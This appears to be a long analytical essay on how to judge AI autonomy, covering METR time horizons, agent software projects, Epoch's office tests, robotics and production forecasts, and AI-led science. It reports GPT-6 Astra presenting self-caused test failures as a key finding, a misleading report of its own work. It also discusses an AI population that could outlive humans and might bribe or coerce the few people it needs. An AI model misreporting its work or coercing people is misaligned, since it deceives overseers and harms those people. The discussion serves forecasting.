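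The Opus 4.5 figure appears in AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, and the Mythos figure appears in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR put the 80% horizon of the Mythos preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, up from 25 minutes for GPT-5 nine months earlier, a doubling about every three months. Both readings have grown, with the gap between them staying at roughly a factor of five.

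The newest figure comes from METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. In the table, the length rises from 50 minutes to 40 hours, or 5.6 doublings, between two models released about 19 months apart. That works out to 3.4 months per doubling, but it is only a rough check on the reported rate because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

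### How much the hours can bear

METR changed the tasks because it was running out of hard ones. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1, but even that had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

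Because there are so few failures to learn from, small choices in the analysis can change the result. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every four months, that is about five weeks of progress, which is tolerable. The uncertainty from having too few long tasks is much worse. At the same rate, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than a year of progress. Cotra also points out that METR has more often had to estimate rather than measure the human times for the long tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review.

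Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so advancing from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A slight gain in skill could therefore move a model's horizon through most of the 2-to-30-minute range, and the trend probably exaggerates how fast AI improved while the best models were in that range. Outside that range, Fithian found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the objection barely affects the figures from 2026.

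METR measures the length of a task by timing people who have never seen the project before, so it compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An engineer who has worked on a program for years might fix in 20 minutes what takes a contractor two hours. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day, much less automate the job. Most jobs also involve other people and aren't scored automatically. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running the automatic checks.

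METR has applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons on these tasks also grew exponentially, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an AI could have a horizon of a week in programming and a few minutes in some other job.

### Huge projects that are cheap to check

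METR's figures look far too low for software engineering (SWE) projects that need few new ideas and let an agent test its own work quickly and cheaply. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tentatively put the 50% horizon on such projects at between a month and several years as of March 1, 2026. The researcher thought this was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks and that a factor of more than 100 was plausible, having earlier expected a factor of four.

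Part of the evidence comes from his own experiments. He gave agents two projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One project nearly matched or even beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor. The agents didn't work entirely alone. He spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start, and later had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He also cites a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

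This is mostly because programs are easy to check. An agent can write a large set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat the cycle until its budget runs out. A bad early decision does little damage because a failed test will eventually reveal it. Easy checking also helps companies train the models, since they can automatically reward a model whenever its program passes. On a difficult AI research task that depended on finding good ideas, the same setup made only as much progress as an expert would in a few days to a little over a week.

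One possible reply, based on METR's definition of a task, is that projects like these are long only because they combine many short tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Redwood's post accepts much of this. It describes a lot of software as a large number of separate things that need doing, and says that agents find it much harder to build distributed systems or algorithm-heavy software one small step at a time.

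The reply is right about what the figures measure, but the achievement is not trivial. The parts of a compiler have to work together, unlike the answers to a thousand mathematics problems. Tests make it possible to split the work because they show whether a change to one part has broken another, so the agent doesn't need to keep the whole design in mind. Agents can therefore replace a great deal of human labor on projects of this kind without having the judgment that people would need to spend a year on one. That judgment matters more to forecasters than to software buyers, who will mostly care about the labor saved.

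Some tasks are easy for a company to score during training but hard for the agent to check while it works. In its post, Redwood guesses that these are closer to hard-to-check tasks than to easy ones. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, for example, a player can't try out a move and take it back, but it is clear at the end who won. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at its base difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Agents can evidently get through a long series of choices without tests to correct them, as long as a few mistakes don't lose the game.

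### Agents at a real office

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

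Epoch's staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The standards that a model misses may also be the hardest to meet. Even a much higher score could leave most of the work unusable. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts.

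In November, Hong (2026) published a new round of tests with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This 17-point gap is a good reason not to infer autonomy from benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

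The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. In November, the models reused existing ideas in their research, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

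That preference matters most for autonomy, because an agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. In Redwood's projects, tests reveal errors. Errors in a research report or a chart cause no visible failure, so an agent that rates its first draft highly has no reason to revise it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered graph, while the human designer made a simple one.

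Epoch's test is limited to one small organization, whose staff are unusually demanding about research and graphics. Few new employees would meet every requirement on a first attempt either, but they would get comments and try again. The result therefore shows only that nobody at Epoch could send out the models' work without reading it first, not that the models are useless for these tasks.

METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgment to its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI tests designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the report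 that no test was useful, unless a test could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the models have improved, though Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work this hard to check.

Estimates differ on how far METR's original tasks overstate performance on ordinary work. In March, Redwood's researcher thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that the gap was not growing quickly. In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the gap was enormous and widening. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI itself says its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original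 ones.

However, Naam estimates the METR side of his ratios from each model's score on Epoch's index, so an error in that conversion would look like a gap between tests and reality. His figures are also for 80% success, where messy work may hurt performance most. I expect the true gap to lie between the two estimates, but OpenAI's admission and Epoch's results both suggest that a factor of two is too small for work that needs judgment.

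### When the stage has been reached

One published test is whether AI can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to reconsider any plans that assume slow progress once it can. Redwood's results suggest that AI had passed this test by March 2026 for software that is easy to check, if a system that needs reminders still counts as autonomous. The evidence is weaker for software in general, because an AI with a 50% time horizon of a week still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

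Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how serious a failure is and who would notice it. An agent that fails half the time may still work without supervision if tests catch every failure, because a company can throw away the bad programs. But if only a person can tell a good report from a bad one, somebody has to read all of them, and the agent is no longer working alone in any useful sense. An 80% horizon doesn't solve this problem, since the reader still wouldn't know which fifth of the reports to reject.

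A fair test of autonomous agency would use real tasks from one kind of work. The agent would get what a new employee gets and proceed without intervention until it submits its work as finished. It would pass if the people who normally review such work accepted the agent's without repairs about as often as they would accept a competent colleague's. Some tasks should contain a mistaken assumption or an early setback, to test whether the agent can recover.

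By that standard, AI has reached the stage for well-specified software with cheap and thorough tests, provided the buyer cares more about what the program does than how tidy the code is. Everyday programming inside a company is a borderline case. Redwood and Naam give different estimates largely because they disagree about how much of this work is messy, and AI will reach the stage sooner at companies with good tests. It has not reached the stage for research reports, graphic design or experiment planning, at least by Epoch's standard.

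AI has reached this stage for one small job at Epoch, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from its test and now partly automates the work. Each further task that Epoch drops for the same reason will be better evidence of autonomy than a few more points on the average score.

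## When can AI be said to control the physical world?

Epoch's office tests involved documents, charts and code. To control the physical world, an AI must show the same independence when it acts through a machine. Many machines only appear to have this independence.

Most industrial robots follow a script. An arm may weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times without perceiving the car, and if the frame arrived a hand's width out of place, the arm would miss the joint. *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), does not count scripted or remotely steered robots as autonomous, which excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use.

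Remote steering, or teleoperation, is harder to spot. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* describes a video of one of Tesla's Optimus robots, which were serving drinks at an event. The robot reached up as if to remove headphones and fell over, apparently because a distant operator had just taken off a headset. Other robots work alone until something goes wrong and a person takes over. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Such a fleet may be a good business, but the hours it works don't measure how much of the job the AI can do. That depends on how often people step in, and whether they answer a question or move the arm.

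Edited videos are also weak evidence of physical control, because companies choose which attempts to show and often speed up the footage, sometimes tenfold. Software that directs a person's hands does not qualify either. When a technician follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece, the technician supplies the touch, balance and grip, so the AI has shown only that it can work out what to do.

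### From camera images to movement

Many of the newest robots for handling objects use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, which gives it some knowledge of everyday objects and how people use them. Someone then teleoperates the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, and the model learns to predict the operator's movements from the camera images. Teleoperation is easy to confuse with autonomy partly because the same robot may perform the same task under an operator's control during training and without an operator later.

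When the robot works alone, the model receives the latest camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove". It then outputs a command, which for an arm is typically seven numbers: three for the direction and distance to move, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The arm moves a little, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the plate is on the stove or the attempt fails.

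In other designs, the company 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, and Skild AI trains its models on huge numbers of simulated robots. These designs all use broad training before the specific task. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with training a separate model for each task. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

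### Why hands lag behind text and code

Robotics companies have to produce most of their own training data because nobody had been recording hand movements on anything like the scale of the existing text that language models learned from. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of future progress depends partly on the supply of good data.

In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson estimates that each step toward handling new situations takes about ten times as much data. If two days of demonstrations were enough for one table under one lamp, coping with other tables might take 20 days, and coping with other lighting as well might take 200.

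Touch is a more contested obstacle. In September 2025, Holson set 15 household challenges, expecting the hardest to last a year or more, and the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Holson had thought that tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of touch, but the company's robot did both without force sensors. A camera near the fingers can show the rubber on the gripper bending or the bread being crushed, and the model infers the force from that. But a camera is little help in finding keys at the bottom of a pocket, and Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will do that. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics works on robot touch, told Fortune (2025) that much of the research remains to be done.

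Robots are also harder to test than software. A coding agent can run its program against thousands of tests overnight. Testing a robot takes either a large simulation or real hardware, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that with real hardware, the scene must also be reset after each attempt. Robots therefore mostly lack the easy testing that let software agents finish enormous projects.

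Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because small errors matter less. A robot can cross a room while 10 centimeters off course, but it will miss a glass if it misjudges the glass's position by that much. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, so skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain's assessment, published on February 10, 2026, covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they reviewed evidence on the best robot of any shape, looking at its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new places and objects. They did not run the robots themselves. Their verdicts are informed judgments based on evidence that included company videos, papers, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists.

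The scale has five categories. "Early research" means that robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means that they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means that they have most of the required abilities in controlled settings. "Pilot" means real use within a limited area or scope, and "production" means commercial use with proven economic value.

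| Task | Verdict | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots manage exposed ports, not cramped cases |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person still drives the screws |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | No success shown with new keys or locks |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Over 95% accuracy for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
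| Pick and place varied items | Production | Robots work in real warehouses |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No robot has learned new recipes from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does all three parts of the job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag |
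| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Good on simple items, worse on jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, often not at the first try |
| Transport a person inside a building | Pilot | No single robot has every skill |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Real customers, small zones |
| Maneuver underwater | Production | Companies sell the service for inspections |

Robots have a different advantage in each of the two tasks in production. Amazon can build the warehouse around its Vulcan arm, which picks items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed. The arm still stands in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. An underwater vehicle has to work with the seabed as it is, but it doesn't need to touch anything if it only takes pictures. A home robot has to handle objects in a space that wasn't built around it.

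Rivière and Denain identify transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining, as the main bottleneck. Their evidence on Holson's challenges shows why completing a task once is not enough. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, and the company had collected up to nine hours of demonstrations for most of the tasks. In the videos, the robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock.

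Among household tasks, laundry has the most encouraging results. Physical Intelligence's model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without human intervention, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, reportedly at 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, so the 60% figure seems high unless the fold was elaborate. A separate commercial deployment folded more than 200,000 towels in three months. But towels are much alike, and no company yet sells a robot service that handles everything in a family's laundry basket.

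The verdicts depend on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Their cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so it ranks below watering plants even though robots have made omelets and sandwiches. They acknowledge that this standard is harder than the one they set for furniture assembly. An easier definition might have moved cooking up a category without any improvement in robots.

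They consider speed a lesser problem because robots, though typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does the equivalent of 6.7 hours of human work, nearly a full shift, while one working at a tenth does only two. The argument therefore holds for faster robots and for chores that can be done while the owner is out, but a slow robot in a factory would still be a poor replacement for a worker.

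### What newer tests add

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reported Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with a 95% success rate on T-shirts, because the average depends heavily on which tasks the test includes, and companies prefer to demonstrate tasks their robots do well.

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), Anthropic tested whether general-purpose language models could control robots, giving them several kinds of control over mostly simulated robots. When the models directed an arm in a simulated kitchen move by move, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers had to pause the simulator while the models computed each action. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about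 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

The models did much better when a separate, already trained system handled the movements. In one experiment, they supervised a vision-language-action model and could overrule actions they expected to fail. Even the best supervisors made performance slightly worse overall than when the robot model worked alone, because they sometimes interfered with good actions. But the strongest supervisors helped on tasks that the robot model could not do by itself. Newer models were better supervisors, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones, so these results probably underestimate what such a combination can do now.

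This suggests that progress in language models will first improve robots' planning and error detection. Keeping a humanoid upright will still depend on fast, specialized control.

### What a cup of coffee would show

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The robot would have to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use them. The test is popular because anyone can understand it and judge the result.

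It is also a good test of transfer, because the robot can't have practiced in that kitchen and has to search cupboards, recognize an unfamiliar appliance and complete the steps in order. Rivière and Denain reviewed kitchen robots and found that, apart from things like closing a microwave door, the robots had done little with appliances other than dishwashers.

But one cup of coffee is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. If a robot succeeded in 20 homes in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes. The difficulty also varies with the kitchen, since a capsule machine needs little more than a capsule and a button press, while a stovetop pot has to be unscrewed, filled and watched. A fair version of the test would specify the range of machines, forbid teleoperation and report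 every attempt. Even then, a robot could pass and be unable to change its own battery, let alone maintain a power station.

Coffee also appears in a Forecasting Research Institute survey of its panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* quotes the panel's slowest scenario for the end of 2030, in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. Such a robot would fail Wozniak's test, which requires it to work in an unfamiliar kitchen without help.

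According to the post, this is a very ambitious choice for the slowest scenario. That objection seems fair for robotics. In February 2026 no robot could clean a whole kitchen, and a panelist who expected little change by 2030 had no slower scenario to choose. The Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI doesn't help with robotics either, because its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

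Other forecasts address household robots more directly, though each describes a different robot. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). A prediction market gave a 49% chance that a general household robot that does chores very reliably will be developed by the same date (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). Much of the difference probably comes from the second forecast's reliability requirement. Price is the easier condition, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500.

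People in the industry are more cautious about general-purpose robots. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in August that truly versatile humanoids could take five to ten years if development is slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). Wang has a commercial reason to give an earlier date, which makes this estimate more credible.

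### How fast factories could build the robots

A better AI model can be running on millions of computers within days, but each new robot takes time to build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), Epoch's companion study from April, estimates how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that people, not superintelligent AI, manage the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build other robots.

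They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million a year by 2031, but they don't trust it. Most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than work, and doubling is easy when the numbers are tiny. Four-legged robots, which companies already buy for inspection and security, are a better guide. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them, with output doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms was 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years.

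The study uses wartime production to estimate the effect of a sudden jump in demand. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the annual multiplier rose by a factor of about 2.2. In the cases the study considers most comparable, this factor ranges from 1.4 to 2.2. The calculation assumes the jump comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 and compounding for three years gives roughly 9 million a year by the end of 2030, while using 2.2 gives more than 30 million. The study rounds this range to 10 to 30 million.

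The range depends on which wars and products one counts. The war in Ukraine raised the multiplier for small attack drones only about 1.2-fold, while US synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year in the 1940s.

Denain and Rivière then examine what would limit production. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory.

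The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid in the study's parts list needs six, so current supply could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they used every reducer made. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and the study expects supply to grow at least fourfold by 2030, or 10- to 30-fold if demand surges.

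| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million a year |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million a year | 8–15 million a year |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million a year | 300–500 million a year |

These figures all assume the jump in demand. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030, just below the bottom of Epoch's range (Fortune, 2026). For the United States alone, JPMorgan expects 300,000 to 400,000 a year by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Such forecasts count machines regardless of what they do, so they could be met even if most of the humanoids were used only for demonstrations.

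### An AI population that needs nobody

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is the strongest version of physical-world control. If every human died, the AI systems could keep running by maintaining the power supply and replacing worn-out machines and chips. But to keep multiplying, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. Cotra adds that they would eventually need new science, because materials would run short and their industry might heat or pollute their surroundings.

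The milestone also depends on deployment. AI might be able to run a power station, but if people were still doing the maintenance when everyone died, there might be no robots on site to take over. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, and forecasts of the milestone reveal an important disagreement between her and anyone who expects them to be slower. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows which of those jobs are indispensable.

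In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years. In their debate, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Their first disagreement is about why today's humanoids aren't useful. Cotra suspects the AI is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and the production trend has already begun. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, especially the hands, which need many touch sensors and precise movements. Physical Intelligence's success with simple grippers and no force sensing is evidence for Cotra's view. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines the robots operate, with bigger knobs, for instance.

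Lee's case is stronger on durability. A human body can work for decades, and a smarter AI model doesn't stop a robot's elbow motor from wearing out. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each worked for five years, the population would level off at 50 million. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, the same factories would sustain fewer than 200,000. Epoch's production figures therefore don't determine how many robots would be working at any one time.

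Lee also expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good prototype and 100 million or more affordable robots. That looks slow beside Epoch's more ambitious estimates, since if output reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, total production would pass 100 million during the fourth year. But Lee bases his expectation on robots that already worked. Six years ago, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't, perhaps because of maintenance costs and thin profits.

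**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on workers who know that one particular machine needs one particular setting. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn the rest through trial and error. Such training requires companies to automate the work while the experts are still there to learn from, and the trial and error requires quick learning in unfamiliar physical situations, which Rivière and Denain found that robots rarely demonstrate.

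**Incentives.** Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating chip factories would be hugely profitable. Lee doubted it, since the factories have probably automated most routine work already and replacing the remaining staff would mainly save their salaries. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, because the chipmaker TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand from AI companies. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wondered whether the shortage was of workers or of expertise. Collier then raised the thousands of obscure parts further up the supply chain, where a specialized robot might never pay for itself. This is the main reason Cotra's forecast depends on general-purpose robots.

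Lee expects companies to keep using simple robots for 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry boxes to it. The remaining human tasks are spread across mines, forests and telephone poles around the world, so he thinks civilization would still need far more than a few thousand people. He accepts that AI could direct these workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks weaker milestones of this kind may matter more for policy, since an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or coerce them.

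**Routes without humanoids.** Lee suggests that steel and plastic may never match some features of the human body, such as a finger that heals after a cut. He notes that engineers can build airplanes but are nowhere close to building a real bird. Cotra replies that AI might not need humanlike robots, because a superintelligent system could direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. This second route makes Cotra's forecast harder to test, because slow progress in robotics would be evidence against only part of it.

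Lee and Cotra agree on most of what to watch in the next few years: how many humanoids companies build, what the robots can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. They differ on specialized robots. Lee would see rapid progress in specialized robots, with few humanoids, as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would count any robot that takes over more of the work of producing AI. She wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it still needs. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions.

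## When does AI lead scientific research instead of assisting it?

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would eventually need new science as well as maintenance, and AI's research record is uneven. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. A month earlier, Epoch AI reported that two recent models had spent thousands of dollars on experiments but failed to match a method for training AI that people had just invented.

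Research combines several kinds of work: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running tests, judging what the results mean, and persuading other scientists to accept them. A biologist might ask why a strain of yeast can't make a certain nutrient, guess that a particular gene is broken, replace the gene, and measure the yeast's growth. She then has to decide whether faster growth means that she guessed right or that something contaminated the plate, and convince her colleagues.

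An AI could do all the work between choosing a research question and judging the result, and do it very well, while remaining an assistant. The head of a large laboratory may not have run an experiment in years. She leads because she decides which question is worth a year of the group's time and whether a result is solid enough to publish. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) divides discovery into four stages, from observation and hypothesis to validation, and leaves people to set the broad direction and evaluate the discoveries. An AI could therefore complete all four stages without leading the research.

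### Six levels of scientific autonomy

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades AI systems by how much people intervene in the research.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Calculations and searches on request | All the scientific work |
| 1: Task | One bounded task, such as analyzing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Several linked tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
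| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments on a fixed question, then updates its model | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4: Research program | Forms its own smaller questions within a broad field, and takes them through to conclusions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself |

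Adam, a robot that King's group built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, shows how a closed loop works. It stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, picked experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran them with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Suppose three genes are equally likely to be responsible for a reaction. Adam might pick a test that comes out positive 90% of the time if gene A is responsible and 10% of the time otherwise. A positive result would raise gene A's probability from 33% to 82%, which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.067). A test with the same expected result for all three genes wouldn't change the probabilities, so there would be no reason to run it.

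Adam fits Level 3 because its designers had fixed the domain and the kinds of experiment it could do. AI reached Level 3 that long ago in one narrow area of biology, which suggests that the levels are a poor measure of scientific merit. King likewise argues that a Level 3 system can make an important discovery, while a Level 5 system can produce trivial or wrong work. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from significance, capability, generality, scale, reliability and risk.

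Wei and colleagues use a shorter, four-level scale that classifies the same systems quite differently from King's. They place Robin, a group of software agents that proposed a new use for an existing drug, at the third level, "full agentic discovery". King lists Robin among systems that cannot run physical experiments automatically, and notes that most such systems depend on objectives people have defined. By King's definitions, Robin looks more like Level 2. A forecast that AI will reach "Level 3" in science could therefore refer to a milestone reached in the 2000s, one reached in 2025, or one not yet reached.

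Level 4 seems the right threshold for scientific leadership, provided the results are also important and other scientists accept them. Requiring Level 5 would be too strict, since funders and ethics boards also set goals, budgets and review points for human professors who lead their research. Level 3 is too low because the AI has no influence over the research question. In August 2026, King judged that no system yet has the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that existing systems rarely decide which problems are important.

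### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The best-known target for AI in science is the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to develop, by 2050, AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries autonomously. King thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

The target requires both autonomy and significance, and it would be much easier to reach without the autonomy. Wei and colleagues suggest a "Nobel-Turing Test" in which an AI makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, but an AI could contribute to such a discovery without leading the research. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but in King's comparison of AI systems, AlphaFold does not automate experiments and cannot revise hypotheses. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

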